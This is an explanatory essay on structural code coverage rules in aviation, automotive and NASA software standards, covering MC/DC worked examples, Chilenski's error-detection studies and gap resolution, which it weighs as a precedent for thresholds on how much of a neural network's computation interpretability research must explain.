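# Code Coverage Requirements in Safety-Critical Software as a Precedent for Interpretability Coverage Thresholds

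## What a coverage requirement is, in software and in neural networks

Code coverage measures how much of a program's code runs during testing. If a program has 200 executable statements and the tests run 150 of them, they have reached 75% statement coverage. The idea goes back to at least 1963, and most programmers use the figure informally, as a hint about where to test next. But the standards used for flight-control software in airliners and braking software in production cars require tests to exercise the program's structure, with stricter measures of coverage where a failure would do more harm.

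A coverage threshold states how much of a system tests must cover, or researchers must explain, before anyone accepts it. Some AI safety researchers want a threshold for neural networks that would require a developer to explain a minimum share of a network's internal computation before trusting it. To judge the analogy, a reader needs to know how the software rules work and what there is to explain inside a network.

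### DO-178C and the software level

The aviation standard is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent as ED-12C. Much of the explanatory literature covers the previous edition, DO-178B, from 1992, which grades software the same way.

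In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable means of showing that software complies with the airworthiness regulations. Manufacturers may propose another means, but a company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. Its users are the firms that apply for approval of aircraft, engines and propellers, and the suppliers who develop the equipment inside them. DO-178C gives them a list of objectives, activities that would satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence to produce. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E.

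Engineers assign the software level from a system safety assessment, not from the software itself. They list the ways each function of the aircraft can fail and grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft, the people aboard and the crew's ability to cope. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024) sets out five classes of failure and the probability the FAA will tolerate for each. The class determines the software level.

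| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
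| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The top row does not mean that level A software has a demonstrated failure rate of one in a billion hours. The probabilities suit physical parts, which wear out and whose failure rates engineers can estimate from tests and service records. A programming error, however, is there from the first day and appears every time the triggering inputs occur. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by engineers from NASA, the FAA and industry, explains the aviation rules. It states that nobody had been able to define objective test measures of software quality, and that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply.

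The FAA explains that engineers have traditionally found design errors in simple systems by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. Complex systems have too many states for that, or states that nobody can even enumerate, so their manufacturers may instead rely on development assurance, a disciplined and documented process for specifying, building and checking the system. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous the process has to be, and structural coverage is one of the items that become stricter. Structural coverage was never meant to be the only safeguard. The same guidance also rules out any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure might be.

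### ISO 26262 and the ASIL

The corresponding standard for cars is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), first published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2011. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The standard covers harm from malfunctioning behaviour, whether caused by a random hardware failure or a systematic one such as a software error. It excludes nominal performance, so it does not apply to harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the task.

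Carmakers and their suppliers use ISO 26262 voluntarily, as Van Eikema Hommes (2016) noted in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a comparison prepared for the US road safety regulator. The standard assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest), the reverse of aviation's scale, where A is the most demanding.

A US Federal Transit Administration study of automated transit buses shows how analysts reach an ASIL. They first listed 55 functions of the driving systems, such as keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They then considered how each function might do too much or too little, act at the wrong moment, or fail to act, and identified 235 malfunctions. Using this method and a second one that looked for unsafe commands from each controller, they found 18 vehicle-level hazards. One was excessive propulsion,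 which can result when the cruise control accelerates more than it should.

A hazard such as excessive propulsion poses a different risk on an open, straight road than at an intersection with pedestrians, so analysts pair each hazard with driving situations. They rate each pair, called a hazardous event, on severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often vehicles are in that situation) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avert the harm). The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D. Lowering any one of them by a step gives ASIL C, and so on down to QM (quality management), which means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. The hazard receives the most stringent grade among its events.

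This leaves room for judgement and abuse. An analyst who describes the situation in great detail (at night, in rain, with a full bus, on a bend) ends up with a combination so rare that its exposure rating drops, which lowers the ASIL. ISO 26262 requires situations to stay broad enough to avoid that. Van Eikema Hommes had a more basic reservation, observing that severity alone can serve as the measure of risk for software, as in DO-178C, and that the industry could improve its exposure and controllability ratings with data from designed experiments. The difference matters for grading AI systems by criticality, because a rare or recoverable failure can qualify software for a lighter process under the automotive approach but not under the aviation one.

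### Requirements-based testing and the code it misses

Testing every possible input is impractical even for small pieces of software. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Testers have to choose which inputs to use, and in aviation they start from the requirements, which are checkable statements of what the software should do. In a requirements-based test, the tester works out the expected result for the chosen inputs from the requirement, without reading the code. Some tests use ordinary values, and others use abnormal ones to check whether the software handles them properly.

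The approach has plain advantages. The list of requirements is finite, testers can prepare while programmers are still writing, and a passing test is evidence that the software does something its users want. But Hayhurst and colleagues gave three reasons why a set of tests can cover every requirement, pass completely, and still leave code unexamined:

- The requirements and design documents may not describe all the behaviour in the finished program. Programmers nearly always have to create structure that the top-level specification never mentions.
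- The requirements may be too coarse, so that one test satisfies a requirement whose implementation has several distinct parts.
- Requirements-based tests cannot confirm the absence of an unintended function, meaning behaviour in the software that no requirement asked for. A tester who works through a list of wanted behaviours has no occasion to look for unwanted ones.

One of their examples illustrates the second reason. The requirement is to monitor a stop light. One programmer sets the variable Red_On directly from the red lamp, and another sets it to true whenever neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. A tester working from the requirement writes two tests, one expecting true when the red lamp is lit and one expecting false when the green lamp is lit. Both versions pass. But the tests don't check the yellow lamp's effect on the second version, and that version also registers a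 red light if a power cut leaves all three lamps dark. The tester had no way of knowing which version the programmer chose. Statement coverage would not have revealed the problem either, because the second version is a single statement and the tests ran it. Finer measures exist to catch problems that statement coverage misses in this way.

Hayhurst and colleagues quote an official clarification of DO-178B, according to which the standard's drafters realised that requirements-based testing could not give complete evidence about unintended functions, and found "a technically feasible solution" in structural coverage analysis. If requirements-based tests show that the software performs every intended function, and coverage analysis shows that those same tests reached and adequately exercised all the code, then little code remains in which an unintended function could go unnoticed. The clarification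 claims only that this combination gives greater confidence. It cannot give proof, because a line of code can run correctly on one input and fail on the next.

The argument works only if engineers keep deriving tests from the requirements. When the analysis finds code that no test reached, an engineer could read the code and write a test that runs it. This would raise the coverage figure, but the engineer would tend to take whatever the code does as the expected result, and no test written that way can reveal that the programmer forgot a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a method of testing. They object even to the phrase "MC/DC testing" (MC/DC is the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C) because it encourages people to confuse the two.

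### What there is to cover in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind, units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots, have billions of weights or more.

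A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. Starting from random values, it runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Training tends to produce whatever behaviour lowers the error on the examples, whether or not the developers wanted or thought of it.

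Ordinary code coverage provides very little information about a neural network. The program that runs a network is short and consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a single input will execute nearly all of it. Full statement coverage would be evidence that the arithmetic routines work, but not that the network can recognise a pedestrian, because that ability lies in the weights, which the program treats as data.

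Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation a trained network performs, based on its weights and activations. It is similar to recovering the logic of a compiled program without its source code. An early obstacle was choosing what unit to analyze, because many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, so their activity has no clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or components inside the network that they treat as one unit of meaning, such as a place name or a line of code with a bug in it. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features from a long list.

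Researchers test explanations of a network's features by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network's internal activity and seeing how the output changes. They do this because labeling a feature does not establish what it does. A correct explanation should predict the change. A coverage threshold for networks would apply to the explained share, which is the fraction of a network's computation or performance that a proposed explanation reproduces. There is more than one formula for this share, and the choice of formula can change the result considerably.

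### The four parts of a coverage threshold

Hayhurst and colleagues describe coverage as a criterion that engineers and auditors can use to decide when testing is sufficient. A percentage alone cannot serve that purpose. Any working threshold, for code or for weights, has to settle four things.

1. The unit counted. In software this is a statement, a decision or a condition inside a decision. A tool can list every one of them from the source code before testing begins, so two auditors will largely agree on the denominator. In a network the unit might be a neuron, a feature or a slice of overall performance, and a list of features is itself the output of another trained model.
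2. The share required. In aviation the target is in effect all of it, with an explanation for anything left over. Proposals for networks have to say whether 100% is even meaningful and, if it is not, why some lower figure should be acceptable.
3. The grading by criticality. DO-178C does this in a way that newcomers seldom expect: the percentage stays put from level to level, and a higher level brings in a stricter measure. An interpretability rule that demanded 70% for a low-risk model and 95% for a dangerous one would have a different structure.
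4. The rule for a shortfall. Aviation engineers have to find out why the tests missed a piece of code and then fix or justify it, a process known as gap resolution. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. It is much less clear what a developer should do about the part of a network that nobody can explain, since no one can delete it on the grounds that no requirement called for it.

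How far the precedent can support a rule for AI depends partly on whether the coverage levels required for software were principled. The drafters could have derived them from evidence about how many dangerous errors remain at each level of coverage, or they could have settled on what was feasible and acceptable to the industry. If they used evidence, interpretability researchers can copy the method. If the levels were a convention, the precedent instead bears on whether a threshold can be useful without such a derivation.

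The case for structural coverage assumes that people wrote the code to meet requirements, that each piece should trace back to one of them, and that an engineer can read any code the tests have not reached. None of this is true by default of a trained network's learned weights. Interpretability would have to supply readable parts before anyone could count how many had been covered.

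## How statement, decision and MC/DC coverage are measured

Many coverage tools add probes to a program's source code, which are small extra instructions that record what runs during a test. The tool compares that record with a list of everything the tests ought to have exercised. Each measure puts something different on the list:

- Statement coverage means that every executable statement has run at least once.
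- Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. A decision is a true-or-false expression, such as the one that follows "if" in an "if" statement.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means decision coverage plus a demonstration that each condition can change its decision's outcome on its own. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no "and", "or" or "not".

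The formal definitions of decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program.

### One decision under each measure

Suppose a program should open a relief valve if a master switch is on (A) and at least one of two pressure sensors reads high (B for the first, C for the second). The code is "if A and (B or C) then act". Three letters give the values of A, B and C in a test, so TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

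The single test TTF achieves statement coverage because it makes the decision true, which opens the valve, and every statement runs. This is weak evidence that the decision is coded correctly, because the valve would also open if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Hayhurst and colleagues cite the software testing author Glenford Myers, who wrote that statement coverage is "generally considered useless", and they regard it as a minimal requirement at best.

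Adding FTF gives decision coverage. With the switch off, the decision is false and the valve stays shut. But B and C have the same values in both tests, so the results would be the same if the program checked only the switch, A, instead of A and (B or C).

Making every condition true in one test and false in another is not enough to fix this. TTT and FFF do that, and they also make the decision come out both ways. But the valve would respond to each test in the same way if the code were instead just A, just B, "A and B and C" or "A or B or C", because changing all the conditions at once does not show the effect of any one of them.

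MC/DC therefore requires a pair of tests for each condition, called an independence pair, in which that condition alone accounts for the change in outcome. Adding TFF and TFT to the two earlier tests supplies all the pairs:

- For A, the tests are FTF and TTF. Only the switch changes, and the valve goes from shut to open.
- For B, they are TFF and TTF.
- For C, they are TFF and TFT.

Four tests are enough for three pairs because TTF and TFF each belong to two of them. The tests would also catch code that checks only A, because it would open the valve on TFF. But four of the eight possible combinations remain untested, so the tests can miss an error. In the C language, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so a programmer who forgets the brackets gets (A and B) or C. That version passes all four tests, yet it opens the valve whenever the second sensor reads high, even if the master switch is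 off.

| Test | Among the four MC/DC tests | A and (B or C) | Plain A | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| FTF | Yes | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| TFF | Yes | Shut | Open | Shut |
| TFT | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| FFT | No | Shut | Shut | Open |
| FTT | No | Shut | Shut | Open |
| TTT | No | Open | Open | Open |
| FFF | No | Shut | Shut | Shut |

The version without brackets passes all four tests. A coverage tool would also report full MC/DC for it, because the same three pairs show the effect of each condition in (A and B) or C. If the tester had chosen FFT instead of FTF, the four tests would have caught the mistake, but either choice satisfies MC/DC for the correct decision.

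Tools also measure coverage on the code as written. If the programmer forgot the sensors and wrote plain A, the decision has only one condition, and TTF and FTF give it full MC/DC. Only a test derived from the requirement, with the switch on and both readings normal, would reveal the omission. MC/DC is more useful in the reverse case. If the requirement mentions only the switch and the programmer added a dependence on the sensors, the tester cannot reach full MC/DC without running TFF or a similar test. That test exposes the unintended function, because the valve stays shut when the requirement calls for it to be open.

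### How the number of tests grows

A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of values, but MC/DC normally needs at least n + 1 tests. The first condition needs a pair of tests. Each further condition can reuse one existing test but needs at least one new one, because two conditions cannot share the same pair. A decision with 36 conditions therefore needs at least 37 tests for MC/DC, compared with about 69 billion to cover every combination.

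Decisions of that size exist, but they are rare. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage Criterion*, extracted every logical expression from five airborne systems with level A software. Of the 20,256 expressions, 16,491 had a single condition, and the longest had 76. Decision coverage, MC/DC and exhaustive testing all require the same two tests for a single condition, so MC/DC required extra work on fewer than a fifth of the expressions. All five systems came from one supplier and used Ada, so the proportions could be different elsewhere.

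About a third of the conditions in this software compared quantities, as in "pressure > 100". MC/DC requires tests to make each comparison both true and false, which readings of 50 and 150 would do here. But those tests would not reveal that the programmer should have written "≥". Chilenski proposed an extension that adds tests at the boundary value, just above it and just below it. He did not determine whether the extra tests would be worthwhile.

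### Coupled and masked conditions

The definition in DO-178B requires the tester to vary one condition while holding all the others fixed, which is not always possible. A programmer could also write the valve decision as (A and B) or (A and C), which is logically equivalent. DO-178B treats each occurrence of A as a separate condition, so this version has four conditions, and the tester cannot change one A without changing the other.

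Chilenski calls conditions coupled when changing one can change another. Strongly coupled conditions always change together, like two occurrences of A in the same decision or the pair "X = 0" and "X ≠ 0". Weakly coupled conditions change together only sometimes. For example, "X = 0" and "X = 1" both change when X goes from 0 to 1, but only "X = 0" changes when X goes from 0 to 2.

Masking avoids the problem. An "and" with one false input is false regardless of its other input, and an "or" with one true input is true regardless of its other input. In (A and B) or (A and C), a false C keeps (A and C) false whatever the value of A, which masks the second A. The pair FTF and TTF then shows the effect of the first A, even though both As change.

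Chilenski compared three forms of MC/DC that differ in how much masking they allow:

- Unique-cause MC/DC is the literal DO-178B definition. Only the condition under examination may change.
- Unique-cause + masking MC/DC lets a strongly coupled condition change too, provided that the logic masks its effect. All other conditions stay fixed. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, had suggested this form, and manufacturers had already used it to certify aircraft.
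- Masking MC/DC lets any other condition change, provided that only the condition under examination influences the outcome.

For A in the original valve decision, three test pairs satisfy the unique-cause form of MC/DC and nine satisfy the masking form. FFT and TTF are a valid masking pair even though all three values change, because (B or C) is true in both tests, so only A can explain the different outcomes.

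How a programmer writes a decision can determine whether full coverage is possible. Chilenski's tables imply that, of the 20,039 expressions with up to six conditions, 58 had no test set that satisfied unique-cause MC/DC. The number was 22 for the intermediate form and 11 for masking. One of these 11 applied a lower limit when a flag was set, in roughly this form: (flag and value > limit − margin) or (not flag and value > limit). The logic is sensible, but to demonstrate the effect of the second "flag", a tester would need a value that is above the limit but not above the limit minus the margin, which is impossible. A rule of 100% MC/DC therefore needs some provision for code that no test set can cover.

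In theory, masking MC/DC could be a much weaker requirement than unique-cause MC/DC. If every test serves in as many pairs as possible, a decision with n conditions needs only 2√n tests, rounded up. The decision with 76 conditions would need 18 tests, compared with 77 under the unique-cause form. In real code, however, Chilenski found that masking MC/DC could cover only 85 of about 20,000 expressions with fewer than n + 1 tests.

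However, masking greatly increased the number of ways to satisfy the criterion. Expressions with six conditions had an average of 10 minimal test sets under the unique-cause form and 790 under masking. With more acceptable sets, the requirements-based tests are more likely to contain one already. Chilenski recommended masking MC/DC for this reason, but the recommendation also depends on masking being about as good at detecting errors as the unique-cause form.

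### Chilenski's error model

To compare how well the forms of MC/DC detect errors, Chilenski defined an error as implementing the wrong Boolean function, meaning that the code gives the wrong true-or-false answer for at least one combination of conditions. Three conditions have eight combinations of values, and a function assigns true or false to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions, one correct and 255 wrong.

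Suppose that all the wrong functions are equally likely. On any single test, 128 of the 256 functions give the correct answer for that combination. One of the 128 is the correct function, so 127 wrong functions pass. Each further test halves the number of remaining functions.

| Measure | Minimum tests | Wrong functions that pass | Share of wrong functions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 1 | 127 | 50.2% |
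| Decision coverage | 2 | 63 | 75.3% |
| MC/DC | 4 | 15 | 94.1% |
| Every combination | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Chilenski's formula gives nearly the same results. If N is the number of combinations of condition values and m the number of different tests, his probability of detection is 1 − (2ᴺ⁻ᵐ − 1) / 2ᴺ. For three conditions, this is 50.4% with one test, 75.4% with two and 94.1% with four. The results differ slightly because he divides by all 256 possible functions, including the correct one.

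For larger decisions the result is close to 1 − 1/2ᵐ, so it depends almost entirely on the number of tests, m. Decision coverage stays near 75% however long the expression is, because its minimum is always two tests, while MC/DC improves with length because its minimum rises. The masking and unique-cause forms of MC/DC differ from each other much less than either differs from decision coverage.

The model's weakness is that its result depends only on the number of tests. Any four different tests, even FFF, FFT, FTF and FTT, catch 94.1% of the wrong functions. The master switch is off in all four of those tests and the valve should never open, so a program that never opened the valve would pass them. Few engineers would consider that set as good as the MC/DC set. The 94.1% figure therefore doesn't support MC/DC's way of choosing tests. Chilenski wrote that it was unknown whether MC/DC would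 do significantly better on real expressions and real errors than the same number of random tests.

The assumption that all wrong functions are equally likely also makes testing look more effective than it is. A wrong function picked at random differs from the correct one on about four of the eight combinations, so a few tests will probably expose it. Programmers' mistakes tend to affect fewer combinations. The missing brackets change the result on only two. If the code opens the valve when exactly one sensor reads high, instead of at least one, the result changes only on TTT, and no set of four tests that satisfies MC/DC for this decision includes TTT.

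Chilenski's second comparison supports the same conclusion. He put deliberate errors, called mutants, into generated expressions and counted how many the minimal MC/DC test sets detected. For three conditions the sets caught about 94%, close to the model. For five conditions the formula gives 98% with six tests, while the unique-cause sets caught 92%, though he had time to analyse only part of the five-condition expressions. The three forms of MC/DC differed by less than one percentage point, or by at most about 1.3 points when he counted mutants that produce the same wrong function only once. These small differences support his preference for masking over the stricter forms. The results are weaker evidence of MC/DC's value on real code, because he had no airborne software with documented faults to test it on.

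### What counts as a decision

All these percentages depend on a list of decisions, and engineers have disagreed about what belongs on it. In ordinary software testing, a decision is a branch point, a place such as an "if" statement where the program takes one path or another. DO-178B defines a decision as any Boolean expression, wherever it appears. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of software specialists from the American, European and Canadian authorities, examined the disagreement in *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002). Its example has the same logic as the valve decision, spread over three lines:

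- X := B or C
- Y := A and X
- if Y then act

On the relaxed reading, only the third line contains a decision. It has one condition, Y, so TTF and FTF give full decision coverage and MC/DC. On the literal reading, the first two lines also contain decisions. Decision coverage then requires X to be false at least once, but X is true in both TTF and FTF. MC/DC requires showing the effect of B and C on X, and of A and X on Y, which takes the same four tests as before.

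Under the relaxed reading, a programmer could move every "and" and "or" out of the "if" statements and into assignments like the first two lines, and MC/DC would then require nothing beyond decision coverage. CAST recommended the literal reading for both measures, because tests should exercise the logic thoroughly wherever it appears, but this recommendation was not official policy. CAST also accepted that manufacturers might propose branch coverage instead of decision coverage, to be judged case by case, provided they had standards and reviews to stop programmers from exploiting the difference. Some engineers used the literal reading for MC/DC and the relaxed one for decision coverage, and interpretations varied even among members of the committee that wrote DO-178B.

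Rapita Systems, a company that sells coverage tools, compared the two readings on one project. The relaxed reading gave about 18,500 decisions and the literal one nearly 2,400 more. Tests that covered all the decisions in the relaxed count and none of the additional ones would score 100% under the relaxed reading and about 89% under the literal one.

Whether coverage is measured on source code or machine code can matter even more. A compiler may turn one line of source into several machine instructions, some of which run only in certain cases. Hayhurst and colleagues cite the testing specialist Boris Beizer, who estimated that tests that run every source statement in logic-heavy code might run 75% or less of the corresponding machine-code statements.

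Engineers measure coverage with tools, and each tool must implement some interpretation of the coverage definitions. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007), written for the FAA, identified 31 commercial coverage tools and ten points on which the definitions could be interpreted differently, including whether declarations count as statements and how to treat a condition that appears more than once.

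Another of the ten concerned short-circuit evaluation, in which a program stops evaluating an expression as soon as the outcome is settled. If A is false in the valve decision, the program never evaluates B or C. Under Chilenski's rules for masking MC/DC, unevaluated conditions cannot have influenced the outcome, so FFF and TTF form a valid pair for A. If the program evaluates every condition, the same two tests are not a valid pair, because both A and the value of (B or C) change. Two tools could therefore disagree about whether the same tests covered the same expression.

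Santhanam and colleagues wrote a prototype test suite to check whether a tool's results matched the DO-178B requirements. They ran it on three of the tools and found anomalies in all three. A trial of three tools with a partial test suite cannot show how common such errors were across the industry, but it does show that a tool's coverage report needed checking too, even though statements, decisions and conditions are all visible in the source code.

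## What the standards require, and what happens to code the tests miss

DO-178C sets the coverage measures that software at each level must meet. ISO 26262 recommends measures but lets a company argue for a different choice, and NASA applies one rule to all its safety-critical software. The three differ less on code that the tests miss, which engineers may sometimes leave in place if they can account for it.

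### The coverage objectives in DO-178C

DO-178C sets out its objectives in tables. Table A-6 concerns whether the finished program meets its requirements. Table A-7, which includes the coverage objectives, concerns whether the testing was thorough enough to show that.

| Objective | What engineers must cover or verify | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | High-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
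| 4 | Low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | MC/DC | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | Decision coverage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Statement coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | Data coupling and control coupling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 | Machine code that does not trace back to the source code | Yes | No | No | No |

High-level requirements describe what the software should do as part of the aircraft system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. Level E software has no objectives. Hayhurst and colleagues list objectives 3 to 8 as they stood in DO-178B, and these objectives carried over into DO-178C. Pothon's (2012) guide to the changes between the editions, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, identifies objective 9 as new to the table.

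The objectives accumulate, so level A software has to meet all seven. Level D software needs a test for every high-level requirement but no structural coverage. Pothon explains that the levels differ in which objectives apply and which of them need independent verification (a check by someone other than the developer). The content of each objective is the same at every level.

DO-178C also settled two older disputes. Its definition of MC/DC officially permits the masking form that Chilenski recommended, which the authorities had already accepted in practice. It also states explicitly that only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage. Robustness tests, which give the program abnormal inputs, count as requirements-based tests, though some engineers had treated them as a supplement. DO-178A, the edition before DO-178B, had instead required structural testing, in which engineers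 write tests from the code, but did not define what type or how much.

Objective 8 covers the connections between software components. Two components have data coupling when one depends on data that the other controls, and control coupling when one influences how the other runs. Suppose one component reads a pressure sensor and passes the value to another, which opens a relief valve above 100 bar. If the first component supplies the value in kilopascals and the second expects bar, the valve will open at 1 bar. Each component could still reach full MC/DC in its own tests.

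Engineers check the design of these connections separately, when they review the architecture and the source code. Pothon stresses that the analysis for objective 8 has to establish how well the tests exercised the coupling. The 2015 conference paper *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* reports that this analysis had been difficult because few tools supported it.

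Objective 9 covers machine instructions that have no counterpart in the source code, such as the array bounds checks a compiler can add. DO-178B already required manufacturers of level A software to verify such instructions, but only in the body of the text, and readers often misunderstood the passage. DO-178C added the requirement to the table and extended it to instructions from the linker and any other tool that helps generate the final program.

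Pothon notes that DO-178C still does not specify what the extra verification should consist of. A supporting document suggests analysing a representative set of source code sequences instead of the whole program. LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025), an article by a tool vendor, describes a more direct method that runs every test three times. The first run confirms that the program works correctly without probes. The second uses probes in the source code, and the third uses probes in the assembly code to reveal instructions that the tests missed.

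This objective comes closest to the situation of a neural network, because it deals with code that a machine produced. It sets no percentage threshold. Engineers must establish that the added code is correct, which they can do because a compiler adds instructions for reasons they can look up.

### The recommendations in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has separate coverage recommendations for software units, which are the smallest parts that engineers test in isolation, and for the integrated software.

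| Measure | Applies to | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Units | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage | Units | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Units | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Function coverage | Integrated software | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
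| Call coverage | Integrated software | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Branch coverage is close to decision coverage. Statement coverage drops to "recommended" at ASIL C and D, presumably because full branch coverage normally means that every statement has run too. Function coverage is the share of functions that ran during testing, and call coverage is the share of calls to those functions that ran. If the program calls a function from three places and the tests reach only one, the function counts as covered but two of the calls do not.

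"Highly recommended" is the strongest of three grades, but it is weaker than a requirement. ISO presents the three unit measures as alternatives, so a company must apply an appropriate combination and should prefer the more strongly recommended ones. It must give a rationale for its choice, even if it chooses only one. At ASIL D, a company that measured branch coverage but not MC/DC would have to argue that this was enough. If it did the same for level A aviation software, it would miss an objective.

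ISO 26262 requires companies to measure the structural coverage of units at every ASIL. For integrated software, it requires this at ASIL C and D and recommends it at A and B. But it does not set a percentage. According to a note in the standard, having no target or a low one is insufficient unless the company gives a rationale, but the standard treats its notes as guidance, not requirements.

A company can reduce the coverage it needs by splitting a safety requirement between independent parts of the system, a technique called ASIL decomposition. The software in each part then has to meet only the ASIL that results from the split. For example, if an ASIL D requirement becomes two ASIL B requirements, MC/DC goes from highly recommended to recommended. Companies that generate code automatically from a graphical model may measure coverage on the model instead of the source code if they have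 evidence that the result is representative of the code.

### NASA and other standards

NASA's *SWE-219*, introduced in edition D of the agency's software engineering requirements (NPR 7150.2), requires project managers to ensure 100% MC/DC coverage of every component identified as safety-critical. The rule has no intermediate grades and applies to small projects too. A project can fall short only if NASA's Technical Authority, the official responsible for such exceptions, approves a waiver with a rationale.

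For software in general, NASA's *SWE-189* suggests coverage levels based on the software's class, from A to D. Classes A and B should reach 100% statement and decision coverage, and class A should also reach 100% MC/DC. In all other cases, the project agrees on a figure with the Technical Authority. Unlike DO-178C, NASA therefore uses negotiated percentages, though not for safety-critical components.

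MC/DC applies to each decision separately, so it does not require tests of every path through a series of decisions. It also does not require tests of every combination of conditions within one decision, as the relief valve example in the previous section showed. NASA's explanation of the rule therefore claims too much when it states that full MC/DC ensures thorough testing of all execution paths. The explanation also lists MC/DC as a DO-178B requirement for levels A and B, but DO-178B requires it only for level A.

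NASA also recommends tools that generate the missing test cases automatically. In aviation, tests written from the code would not count, so an engineer would have to connect each generated input to a requirement and work out the expected result from that requirement.

The guidance makes an allowance for commercial operating systems, for which full MC/DC is often impractical. It describes relying on the vendor's certification and existing tests as common, and advises projects to test the critical functions thoroughly. In practice, even the strictest of these rules exempts some of the code that a spacecraft depends on from 100% coverage.

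IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts, also recommends branch coverage, according to Qt, a company that sells a coverage tool.

### Finding out why code was not exercised

Gap resolution starts only after the engineers have checked that every requirement has a test. Otherwise many of the gaps would simply reflect tests that nobody had written yet. The engineers then run all the requirements-based tests, list the code that did not run, and look for the reason in each case. NASA's guidance gives four possible causes, and Rapita Systems lists the same four. Engineers can tell them apart by answering up to three questions:

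1. Does the code implement an existing requirement? If it does, a test is missing, and the engineers write one from the requirement.
2. If no requirement for this system covers the code, does this system need it? If it does, a requirement is missing. The engineers add the requirement and then the tests for it.
3. If this system does not need the code, does another configuration need it? If so, it is deactivated code, which the engineers can keep if they make sure that it cannot run by accident. If not, it is dead code, and the usual remedy is to remove it.

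Suppose a program controls a relief valve and has one requirement, which is to open the valve when the pressure is above 100 bar and shut it otherwise. The program has six statements:

1. Read the pressure p from the sensor.
2. If p is below 0, go to statement 3; otherwise, skip it.
3. Replace p with the last valid reading.
4. If p is above 100, go to statement 5; otherwise, go to statement 6.
5. Open the valve.
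6. Shut the valve.

The tester checks readings of 50 and 150, and both tests pass. Together they run five of the six statements (83% statement coverage) and produce three of the four possible decision outcomes (75% decision coverage). Neither test uses a reading below zero, so statement 3 never runs. The team's next step depends on why the programmer wrote that statement.

**A missing test.** Suppose the team finds that the tester overlooked a second requirement, that the program should ignore negative readings and use the last valid one. The tester adds a test with a reading of 150 followed by −5, and works out from the requirement that the valve should stay open. The program passes, and coverage reaches 100%. Without statement 3 the test would have failed, because the reading of −5 would have shut the valve.

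**A missing requirement.** Suppose instead that no requirement mentions negative readings. The programmer knew that the sensor reports −1 when its cable breaks, and decided alone to keep using the last valid value. The program does need to respond to a broken cable, so the team has to decide what the valve should do and write a requirement for it. If the cable breaks when the pressure is 50 bar, the program will keep using 50, and the valve will stay shut however high the pressure rises. The team may well decide that the valve should open instead and change the code. If the tester had written a test from the existing code, the expected result would have been a shut valve, and the test would have passed.

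**Dead code.** An early design may have used a sensor that reports −1, before the team switched to one that never gives negative readings. Statements 2 and 3 then have no purpose, so the team removes them and repeats the tests. The tests now run all four remaining statements, and coverage reaches 100% without any new tests.

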